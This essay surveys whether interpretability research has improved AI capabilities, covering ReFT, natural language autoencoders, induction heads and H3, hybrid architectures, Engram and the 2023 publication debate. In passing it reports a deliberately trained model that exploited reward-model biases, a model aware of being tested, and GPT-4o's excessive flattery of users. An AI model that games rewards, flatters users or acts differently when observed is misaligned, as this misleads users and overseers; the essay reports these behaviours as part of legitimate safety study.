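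### Training edits instead of weights

Representation fine-tuning avoids this particular problem because it doesn't train against a detector. *ReFT* (2024) leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small edit to its activations, at chosen layers and tokens, using ordinary examples of the task. Its main version changes an activation vector h as follows:

h ← h + Rᵀ(t(h) − Rh)

The rows of R are a few learned directions at right angles to one another. Rh is the current position of h along those directions, and t(h) is a learned linear function that sets the new position. For example, if there is one direction, R = (0.6, 0.8), and h = (1, 2), then Rh is 2.2. If t(h) is 5, the edit adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8), and h becomes (2.68, 4.24). The size of the edit depends on h, whereas steering would add the same vector to every input.

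The edits are very small. With vectors of 4,096 entries and four directions, one edit has about 33,000 parameters. LoRA, the usual method for fine-tuning a model by training few parameters, needs about 65,000 for a single weight matrix of that width at a typical setting, and it usually changes several matrices per layer. In its published results, *ReFT* trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. It did better than LoRA on commonsense questions but worse on arithmetic.

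This saves less money than the ratio suggests, because training still has to run the whole model forwards and backwards, and LoRA's additions are already tiny compared with the model. Engineers can also merge LoRA's changes into the weights so that they add no computation at run time, whereas a ReFT edit adds some. The saving matters most to a company that stores thousands of customized versions of one model.

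Later work presents ReFT as one method among several rather than the best one. The single-direction method that did better than SAEs but worse than prompting in AxBench belongs to the ReFT family. *HEFT* (2025) combines ReFT with LoRA and identifies interference between learned skills as a remaining problem.

*ReFT* says its method grew out of interpretability experiments that change activations to find out what they represent. The method also relies on the hypothesis that models store concepts along a few directions. But ordinary training finds the directions the method uses, and nobody has to know what they mean.

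### Choosing training examples by their features

Developers can also save money by fine-tuning on fewer examples, if they can tell which ones matter. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) describes two kinds of earlier methods for choosing examples for a particular task. Some estimate how much each example would reduce the model's loss on the task, but a lower loss doesn't reliably mean better answers. Others convert texts into vectors and pick examples that resemble the task. The paper's method instead compares examples by their sparse activations, which it gets from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) also uses SAEs, but to choose examples that differ from one another.

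*Follow the Features* (2026) looks for the features that are most prominent across a dataset. It runs every example through a language model with an SAE attached and ranks the features by their average activation, the length of their direction vector, and an entropy that measures how their activation is distributed. It then ranks the examples by how they express the top features and fine-tunes a model on a small subset of them.

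The study's well-chosen baselines include random selection, training on all the data, and two existing methods that don't need an SAE. S2L tracks how a small model's loss on each example changes during training, and GRAPE selects answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Random selection is the most important comparison because large instruction datasets contain a lot of repetition, so a random subset can do well.

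Even a clear win over these baselines would not show that understanding the features helped. *Follow the Features* selects by statistics and leaves open what the chosen features mean and how they relate to what the model learns. It resembles the pruning methods that measure activations without identifying what the parts do. A full accounting of the method's compute would also include training the SAE and running the entire dataset through it.

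### Tracing a fault to the training data

Words are easier to act on than statistics. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool at Anthropic that describes activations in plain English. One copy of the model receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. A second, shortened copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Reinforcement learning trains the first copy, and ordinary training the second, to minimize the average of

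‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt vector. A description scores well only if it carries the information in the activation. To keep the text readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. The finished autoencoders captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the tool on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the eventual language long before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was not English. The prompt in the Russian case mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed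 "vodka" to "champagne".

The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report fixing the data, so they don't show that removing these examples would stop the foreign-language replies or improve the released model.

Ordinary debugging would probably have found the same fault. An engineer who sees Russian answers to English questions could run a language detector over the training data and list every example where the prompt and response are in different languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question would have produced the same observation with a narrower interpretability tool. That is a fair point about other interpretability tools, but an engineer can search the data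 without one.

A separate test did compare the autoencoder with data search. Researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and planted fake documents about those biases in its training data. AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With the autoencoder, they could find the cause without seeing any training data. Agents that could search the part of the data containing the fake documents found them almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents that could search all of the data mostly looked in the wrong part, and the autoencoder improved their success rate. A developer can always search its own data, so the autoencoder is most useful to it when nobody knows where to look.

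Fluent descriptions can also be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, starting the training from deliberately implausible descriptions. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, which is why the search of the training data was essential in the Russian case. The tool also takes a lot of computing power. Training one for a Gemma model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

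### What the demand for Goodfire's work shows

Goodfire has raised money on the promise that interpretability tools will change how companies build models. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* (2025) describes an early round, in which Anthropic took part, and a product meant to help customers control models and improve their performance. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion "to Design Models with Interpretability". *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of the company's leaders, presents this design work as an addition to Goodfire's earlier work on reverse engineering trained models.

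The company says it aims to make models share human values and is not trying to build a general superintelligence. But it also promises in its essay that models will learn from fewer examples, using feedback in plain language. That would be a capability gain if it worked, whatever the company's motive. The funding shows that investors expect the method to attract customers, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

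*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), relays a report by The Information that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation. The talks took place in the summer, while OpenAI was investigating a series of safety incidents caused by its own models and wanted to understand their behaviour better. No acquisition followed, reportedly because Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

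In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to do "model forensics", which means examining a model's internal computations during training to find unexpected behaviour and its causes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the work covers debugging and alignment and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but that Goodfire will also publish findings. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

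The announced purpose is safety, and OpenAI had strong reasons to pursue it, including a public commitment to independent assessments and a lawsuit from California. Debugging could plausibly improve capability too, since a fault like the Russian replies makes a model less useful as well as less predictable. But neither the agreement nor the reported offer includes evidence that Goodfire's tools have made an OpenAI model perform better.

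## Have discoveries about circuits led to better architectures?

Pruning, steering and fine-tuning all start from an existing model. Interpretability could have a larger effect if it led to a better architecture, because every model built on it would benefit. The best-documented case begins with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic found while reverse engineering small transformers for safety reasons. In December 2022, a team led from Stanford used this work to design an alternative to attention that needs less compute, and several large open models now use related layers.

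### How an induction head works

Induction heads complete repeated patterns: after [A][B] … [A], they make [B] more likely.

Suppose a story about the Dursleys splits their name into the tokens "Durs" and "leys". The name appears at positions 5 and 6, and the model has now reached "Durs" again at position 40. Two attention heads in different layers then produce the next token:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. Position 6 now holds both "leys" and the information that "Durs" came before.
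2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 40 looks for positions that "Durs" came before, and finds position 6.
3. The induction head copies "leys" from position 6 to position 40, which raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, so the model can use it to complete a name that never occurred in training. The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

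Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and tracked it through the training of 34 transformers. The difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) in a short window between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

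To test whether the heads caused the jump, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the whole job. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads.

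The evidence for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues removed no heads from their largest models, and they describe their evidence there as mainly correlational. The jump might happen when a model learns to combine layers, with induction heads being only one of several results. But a designer only needed to know that copying from earlier text is important to language models and that a simple mechanism can do it.

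### Why look for an alternative to attention?

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length, n. State space models avoid these comparisons. They carry a state of fixed size through the text and update it at each token:

x_i = A·x_{i−1} + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the input at token i, x_i the state and y_i the output. In the 2022 versions, the matrices A, B, C and D were the same at every token, so software could process a whole text at once as a convolution. With the fast Fourier transform, the computation grows as n log n, where n is the number of tokens.

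For n = 1,000, n² is 1 million and n log₂ n is about 10,000, so attention needs roughly 100 times as many steps. For n = 100,000, the figures are 10 billion and about 1.7 million, a ratio of about 6,000. These counts ignore constant factors and the multiplications by weight matrices, which grow in proportion to n in both designs and can account for most of the computation on short texts. In practice, the advantage is smaller and appears only on longer texts. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites work in which linear attention, a related family of layers that use less computation, was faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens.

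A state space model also saves memory when generating text, because it stores only its current state instead of a key-value cache that grows with the text.

### From the copying circuit to H3

These models were clearly worse than transformers at language. To find out what was missing, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks, which they say were inspired by Olsson and colleagues' work. In one, a special marker appears twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In the other, called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The table shows percentage accuracy for attention, two existing state space designs (S4D and Gated State Spaces) and the team's new layer, H3.

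| Design | Repeating what followed the marker | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. They built H3 to supply both:

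output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are computed from the input as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state space model that stores the last few tokens, while SSM_diag can hold information for the rest of the text.

In the sequence "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", one part of the layer handles the key "a". When the layer reaches "2", SSM_shift still holds the preceding "a", so the inner multiplication passes the value 2 to SSM_diag, which stores it. At "4", the preceding token is "c", so the product is zero and this part passes nothing to SSM_diag. When "a" appears again at the end, multiplying by Q outputs the stored 2.

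SSM_shift therefore does the job of the previous-token head. Fu and colleagues draw this connection in an appendix, where they sketch how two layers of attention could solve the same task, based on Olsson and colleagues' construction, and note that the first layer approximates the matrix in SSM_shift. This is unusually direct evidence that a description of a circuit shaped a new layer, though the multiplications came from linear attention, which is older than the work on induction heads.

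H3 also did better than S4D and Gated State Spaces on real text, though slightly worse than a transformer. In models with about 125 million weights, trained on the same amount of web text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0 (lower is better), compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for the transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 in the other ten reached 19.6, better than the transformer.

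Pure H3 came closer to transformers in perplexity than in performance on language tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a pure H3 model with 125 million weights averaged 40.4 when given no examples, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size, and 53.9 for the hybrid. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion weights, averaged 56.8 against GPT-Neo's 54.6. Comparisons with GPT-Neo are less reliable than comparisons with a transformer trained by the same team, because the training recipes may differ. When Fu and colleagues trained both the hybrid and a transformer on Wikipedia articles, the two nearly tied, with perplexities of 18.5 and 18.6.

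The circuit research helped make state space models better at language, but it contributed little to their speed. With prompts of 1,536 tokens, a hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a similar transformer. This advantage comes from the fixed-size state, which all state space models have. Earlier state space models trained more slowly than transformers on real hardware, despite needing fewer computational steps. Fu and colleagues fixed this with FlashConv, a faster way to compute the convolution on GPUs that also works for other state space models.

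### Hyena, Mamba and the recall tests

Hyena, published in early 2023, built on H3 by replacing its state space layers with long convolutions. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, H3 closed most of the gap with attention, but it still applied the same update at every token, which was an important limitation.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, removed this limitation by making parts of the update depend on the current token, so the model can store one token and ignore another. Dao was one of H3's two lead authors, and he and Gu again tested their design on an induction task. This is the most likely route by which induction heads influenced Mamba. Orgad and colleagues present that influence as a success for interpretability.

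Researchers also developed the small tests further. *Zoology* (2023) studies how to measure and improve recall in efficient language models, and its acknowledgements thank both Dao and Fu. A 2024 project called MAD (mechanistic architecture design) used a set of such tasks to screen new layers before anyone trained them at scale. These tests may be the most lasting contribution of the circuit research, because a two-layer model takes very little compute to train and can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in perplexity.

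### Hybrid models in 2026

Several large released models now combine a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 places three Gated DeltaNet layers before each attention layer. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi Linear replaces most of its attention layers with a similar type, and Zamba2 inserts shared attention blocks into a stack of Mamba-2 layers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines Mamba and attention, and uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token.

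Gated DeltaNet stores its memory as a matrix S, which returns S·k when the layer looks up a key k. To store a new value v, it corrects the old one:

S ← S + β(v − S·k)kᵀ

Suppose k has length 1, β is 1, the memory returns 2 for k, and the new value is 5. The rule adds only the difference, 3, so the memory now returns 5. Plain linear attention would add the whole 5 and return 7. A separate gate lets older memories fade.

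The makers mix layers mainly to make their models cheaper to run. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA says the mixture gives better accuracy at a given speed, and also emphasizes support for inputs of up to a million tokens. The smallest model in the family runs up to 3.3 times faster than comparable models at equal or better accuracy, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The models in that comparison differ in more than their layers, so the gains can't all be credited to the mixture.

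Qwen3.5 saves memory mainly in its key-value cache. The 9-billion-weight version has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026). Only the attention layers need a cache that grows with the text, so the cache is about a quarter of the size it would be with attention in all 32 layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an engineer's account of training such models, reports that using attention in half the layers wastes cache memory, while using it in only one layer in eight reduces recall. By this account, three teams independently settled on one in four. They found this ratio by training variants and comparing them, so they didn't need a theory of circuits to predict it. But poor recall, the weakness that H3's tests had exposed, limits how many attention layers can be replaced.

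Hybrids can also improve quality. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team found that a Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat a full-attention model on 8 of 9 selected benchmarks, though the team cautions that this doesn't show which component was responsible. Gated DeltaNet includes a short convolution that resembles the smeared keys and SSM_shift. It mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it, before the rest of the layer uses them. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that this convolution covers four tokens in Qwen3.5. The resemblance suggests a link, but an engineer could also have added the convolution by trial and error and kept it because scores rose.

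State space and linear layers are one of several successful ways to process long inputs efficiently. OLMo3 uses the same three-to-one ratio, but its more efficient layers are ordinary attention restricted to the latest 4,096 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses attention throughout. The model compresses its cache, shares it between layers and stores it in 4 bits, so the part that grows with the text takes only 890 bytes per token, compared with 327,680 in the 80-layer example used earlier.

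### Did interpretability lead to Engram?

The same DeepSeek model contains a memory module called Engram, which has a more recent connection to research on model internals. Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026). They argue that transformers waste early layers working out familiar names and phrases. As evidence, they cite a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who translated a model's internal state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text, layer by layer. In the first two layers, the state represented Wales as a country. By layer 4 it represented a royal title, and it didn't represent Diana herself until layer 6.

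Engram looks such phrases up instead. At each token, it uses the last two and the last three tokens to select rows from very large tables, and joins the rows into a vector e. It then computes a key k and a value v from e, and compares the key with the residual stream h:

α = σ(norm(h)ᵀ norm(k) / √d)

where σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1, and d is the length of the vectors. The module multiplies v by α before adding it to the stream, so it can suppress an entry that doesn't fit the context. The tables can sit in ordinary computer memory, because the software knows which rows it needs as soon as it has the tokens. In tests with a table of 100 billion numbers, this slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

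The main comparison is well controlled because both models have 26.7 billion weights, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. To make room for Engram, the team cut the selectable experts from 72 to 55. The MMLU score rose from 57.4 to 60.4, and the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9. In one test of finding several facts in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

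After training, Cheng and colleagues used interpretability tools to explain the gain. They applied the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. The Engram model's early layers were already closer to its final prediction than the baseline's early layers were to its own. The researchers also compared the two models' activations and found that layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the baseline. They infer that Engram in effect makes the model deeper. This is plausible, but similar activations don't prove that the later layers use the freed capacity for reasoning. Comparing the Engram model with a baseline that had more layers would test the claim more directly.

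The team thus used interpretability both to argue for the design and to explain its success. It's hard to say how much the argument influenced the design, since researchers can write an introduction after they have a working module. The team chose Engram's position and size by experiment. A single module worked best at layer 2, which agrees with the earlier findings about names. Giving Engram 20–25% of the spare capacity worked best.

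The idea of looking up short sequences of tokens is also much older than this research. N-Grammer had added such lookups to transformers by 2022, and *NGM* (2026) lists several recent designs with similar memories. DeepSeek would probably have had good reason to try one even without the study of Diana's name. But if that study did prompt the design, it has influenced a very large model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters alongside the 552 billion in the rest of the model. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the Engram parameters are in blocks 2 and 15, as in the original experiment.

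### Repeating layers without training

Developers can also change a model's structure without retraining it, by running some of its layers twice. In mid-2024 the developer David Noel Ng, who writes as dnhkng, repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, he reports that the modified model took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Repeating seven of the model's 80 layers requires no extra weights but adds about 9% to the computation for each token.

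Ng found the block by trying different blocks and scoring the resulting models on hard mathematics questions and a test of emotional intelligence. *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026) reports that repeating a single layer did nothing, repeating blocks of about seven layers helped, and repeating longer blocks made the model worse. Ng concludes that training creates "discrete functional circuits" that work only as a whole. However, the scan measured the model's answers rather than its internal computations, so the circuits are his explanation for the result and didn't guide the search.

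Other experiments found different patterns. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, often got a significant gain by repeating the attention layers at the start of a model, and afterwards analysed attention to explain it. *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist's test of 667 configurations on a small model, reports a gain from repeating a single layer. The best of 667 results will be partly due to luck, so the gain needs to be confirmed on questions not used in the search.

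### What would have happened without induction heads?

H3 remains the clearest case of a circuit finding that changed an architecture, and unlike the work on attention sinks, it drew on research with an explicit safety purpose. This is why it alarmed some safety researchers in 2023. But state space researchers already had most of what they needed, including an efficient layer, a way to train it in parallel, and the multiplications from linear attention. They also had one of H3's two tests, associative recall, which Fu and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper by Ba, Hinton and others on "fast weights", a form of short-term memory in neural networks. The older state space designs scored 78% and 86% on that test while attention scored 100%, so the test would have revealed their weakness in recall even if nobody had discovered induction heads.

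The marker task made the weakness much more obvious, because Gated State Spaces scored 6.8% on it, close to chance. Olsson and colleagues' work also gave the Stanford team a two-step mechanism to imitate and a reason to expect that success on such a small task would carry over to real language.

The results in "Hungry Hungry Hippos" suggest that H3's ability to copy mattered less in hybrids. Without attention, H3's perplexity was 3 points better than that of Gated State Spaces. With two attention layers added to each design, H3 scored 19.6 and Gated State Spaces scored 19.8. Attention layers can form induction heads, so a hybrid has less need for another layer that can copy using little compute. The Gated State Spaces hybrid came from earlier work and already beat the transformer, which scored 20.6.

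Today's hybrids are larger and have better low-compute layers, so the difference of 0.2 may not apply to them. Gated DeltaNet's memory stores key-value pairs in a matrix, an idea the Qwen team traces to work on fast weights published in 2021, before the paper on induction heads. Without that paper, state space researchers would probably have taken longer to find out what their models lacked, but hybrid models would very likely still exist.

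## How large has the spillover been so far?

H3, the layer whose designers imitated induction heads, set off a public argument among AI safety researchers in 2023. Some saw it as the first real example of interpretability research speeding up AI development, and wanted researchers to publish less. Others replied that H3 had not improved any leading model and probably never would. Neither side had much evidence, because interpretability had produced few practical results. The evidence since then suggests that the spillover from published work has been small, but it doesn't support all the reasons people gave for expecting a small spillover.

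### Why some researchers expected a large spillover

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, gave an early warning in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research and didn't think the field was close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if the field ever understood models well enough to matter for safety, he expected it to come across serious capability improvements before it solved the safety problem. He thought researchers would have to stop publishing before that point and share their findings only with people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepted that secrecy would slow the research, and thought it far more important to keep direct capabilities work private.

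This is a forecast about a successful field, so a small spillover from an unsuccessful one doesn't refute it.

Other safety researchers gave a reason to expect that order. If a tool could explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, fully enough for a programmer to write the same algorithm by hand, anyone with that tool could probably improve the program too. On this view, safety and capability belong to "one tech tree", and a better understanding of networks helps both about equally. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will serve safety and which capability, just as the same physics led to nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. A tool too weak to improve a model would then also be too weak to make it safe, and the lack of gains by 2023 would show only that the tools were bad.

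Another argument was that a finding that could improve either capabilities or safety would be used for capabilities first, because far more people work on capabilities and improvements there are easier to find and test. But if there are many easy ways to improve a model, one more adds little, while a workable approach to a safety problem that nobody can solve may be very valuable.

This objection applies to the work on long inputs. Companies could already save more cache memory by sharing keys between heads and by rounding the stored numbers, so the work's figures overstate how much it helped to know which heads retrieve facts.

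One reply to Soares predicted that companies would need interpretability more as models got larger. Most advances in machine learning had come from trying changes and keeping those that raised scores, but each trial costs more on a larger model, so researchers might look to interpretability for ideas instead. This is plausible, but there is little public sign of it yet. The Qwen team still found its attention gate by comparing variants, and DeepSeek chose where to place Engram the same way. Both teams kept the trials affordable by running them on models much smaller than the ones they released.

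### Why others expected a small one

The sceptics said that researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before H3, but that none of those improvements had reached the strongest models. They expected the same of H3, because most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping once the networks are large enough. This reasoning comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that simple methods with more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

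That forecast was about half right. Later designs soon replaced H3, but models with hundreds of billions of weights now mix attention with Mamba or related layers, so the general approach survived scaling. Most of what survived did not come from interpretability research. The work on induction heads contributed H3's ability to copy, which mattered little once the model also had attention layers.

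One sceptic challenged opponents to name a single substantial advance in leading models that research on model internals had decisively influenced. The usual answer in 2023 was Hyena, H3's successor, which was meant to allow much longer inputs, but no leading language model is known to have adopted it. The best candidate today is probably the learned sink term in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but OpenAI hasn't published how much it helps, and the analysis behind it was not done for safety. Engram is part of a very large model, but its designers might well have tried it without interpretability research.

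Nobody has publicly met the challenge, but it is a hard test for any research, since very few papers of any kind have decisively improved a leading model. Many small savings could also together speed up AI development significantly, even if none of them met the challenge on its own.

The same sceptic proposed settling such questions by applying a safety technique to a model and checking whether its scores rise on safety tests, general capability tests or both. This works for techniques that change a model. Goodfire's training with probes, for example, reduced false claims and barely changed general benchmark scores. But this test would not have detected the gain from H3, because describing an induction head doesn't change any model's score. The gain came later, when a different team built H3.

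There was also a practical case for open publication. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people work on interpretability and 20,000 on capabilities. A result that makes the first group 5% more productive and the second 0.05% more productive is equivalent to adding ten researchers to each. Supporters of publication compare the percentages and see a large gain for safety relative to capabilities, while opponents compare the absolute amounts because they care about how much sooner dangerous systems arrive. Which comparison is right depends on whether safety mainly needs to catch up with capabilities or mainly needs more time.

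Another reply to Soares argued that he underestimated the cost of secrecy because he thought of interpretability as a search for one great insight. If it is more like building software, tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix things. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier within five years if everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. That figure was an illustration, but few others in the debate have given any figure for the spillover, and nothing since 2023 suggests an acceleration of six months.

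A related worry in 2023 was that methods that make a network easier to interpret usually make it perform worse, which would keep spillover small but also discourage companies from using them. This tradeoff doesn't always hold. For example, register tokens cleaned up the attention maps of image models and slightly raised the scores of some of them.

### Deciding finding by finding

Some of the people closest to the dispute took a middle position and thought that whether to publish a finding should depend on how much it helps safety compared with capabilities. They expected findings to help capabilities work by improving models directly, suggesting new designs, or giving engineers tools to find faults faster. By April 2023, they knew of two capabilities papers motivated by induction heads, but of no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable.

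They ranked foundational insights as the riskiest kind of work because these could change architectures or training. Detection methods such as probes seemed less risky, and a paper that described one more circuit seemed hardly risky at all. A researcher with a risky result would show it to a few trusted people before posting it on a safety forum, and only later, if at all, submit it to a conference. They advised caution in doubtful cases because a published result can't be withdrawn, but they told beginners not to worry about a first project.

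Later evidence doesn't support the low ranking for probes, which have since been used to shorten chains of reasoning and provide training rewards that take little compute. Foundational work on circuits, meanwhile, mainly contributed to H3. The criteria were about whether a finding might lead to a new architecture, but a detector can be valuable immediately if it detects something customers want, such as a correct answer. Neither probe result has been confirmed in a deployed commercial model, so these results are evidence about the ranking more than about the total spillover.

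The same people also argued that a few findings, such as the original transformer paper, account for most of the impact of research. This is harder to test. It means that someone who publishes five harmless results has learned little about whether the sixth will be harmless. For the same reason, a small spillover across dozens of papers doesn't rule out a large one from a single future paper. It does show that the typical paper is not a danger, and advice about publication has to cover typical papers as well as rare ones.

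### Potts's list of successes

Potts, the Stanford researcher who counts studies of attention sinks as interpretability, defends the field against the charge that it has not improved anything. His examples go back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what the layers of an image classifier respond to and used it to build a better classifier. They found problems in the first layers of the leading network of the day, which led them to use smaller filters placed closer together. This work predates the safety community's interest in interpretability, and later designs soon outperformed the classifier.

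He also answers the Bitter Lesson directly. A method based on interpretability, he argues, doesn't have to build human knowledge into a network, and his example is position encoding. Early transformers learned a separate vector for each position in the text and added it to the token's embedding. A model trained on 2,000 positions had no trained vector for position 2,001, so more computing power alone would not have given it long inputs. Most current models use relative schemes instead. In the common rotary version, the software turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the effect of position on their match depends only on

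(m − n)θ

where θ is a fixed angle for each pair of entries in the vectors. Tokens at positions 5 and 8 are then related in the same way as tokens at positions 105 and 108.

Rotary encoding is a simple change that survived scaling, but it is a poor example of interpretability. Its designers started from the requirement that a match should depend on distance and worked out the formula from that, without needing to find out what any trained network was doing. Potts counts this as interpretability "in a broad sense" and believes that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. By that definition, interpretability has obviously improved models, because the term covers much of ordinary machine learning research. The 2023 dispute was only about what safety researchers add by publishing their work on model internals.

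The survey and citation study by Mosbach and colleagues gives some support to Potts's view of analysis in general, but it has the same limitation, because it didn't separate research done for safety from the rest.

Potts is more critical of the field's contribution to safety. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without anyone examining circuits or activations. Potts concluded that he still had no safety success story to point to. He also advised the field to make more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". If researchers follow that advice, interpretability may improve models more often, but fewer of the gains will be spillovers, because improving models will be the goal.

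### What weak tools imply

By 2025 the most ambitious tools were clearly not working as well as people had hoped. SAEs had mostly failed to improve on ordinary probes in Google DeepMind's tests, and had done worse than plain prompts in AxBench. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that teams that mapped the same model with different dictionaries got different features. It also reports that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

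Sceptics can say that a method that works less well than a prompt will not make a leading model more capable. People who believe in one tech tree can agree, and add that it will not make a leading model safe either. Both expect little spillover from weak tools and would disagree about what happens when the tools improve, so we can't tell from the failures of SAEs which is right.

Some evidence suggests that an insight can make models safer without making them cheaper or more capable, and vice versa, at least when the understanding is shallow. The vector that Anthropic subtracted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made the audit more informative, but had no obvious use in making the model more capable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's new direction, Nanda (2025) points out that simple steering worked better here than more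 complex methods. StreamingLLM, by contrast, made models cheaper to run without making them any safer. The tech tree argument could still be right about deep understanding, such as the ability to rewrite AlphaGo by hand, but nobody has achieved that level of understanding for a large network.

Two large companies have since moved their interpretability teams away from that goal. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help the development of very capable AI go well. It now tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designs new ones only when those fail.

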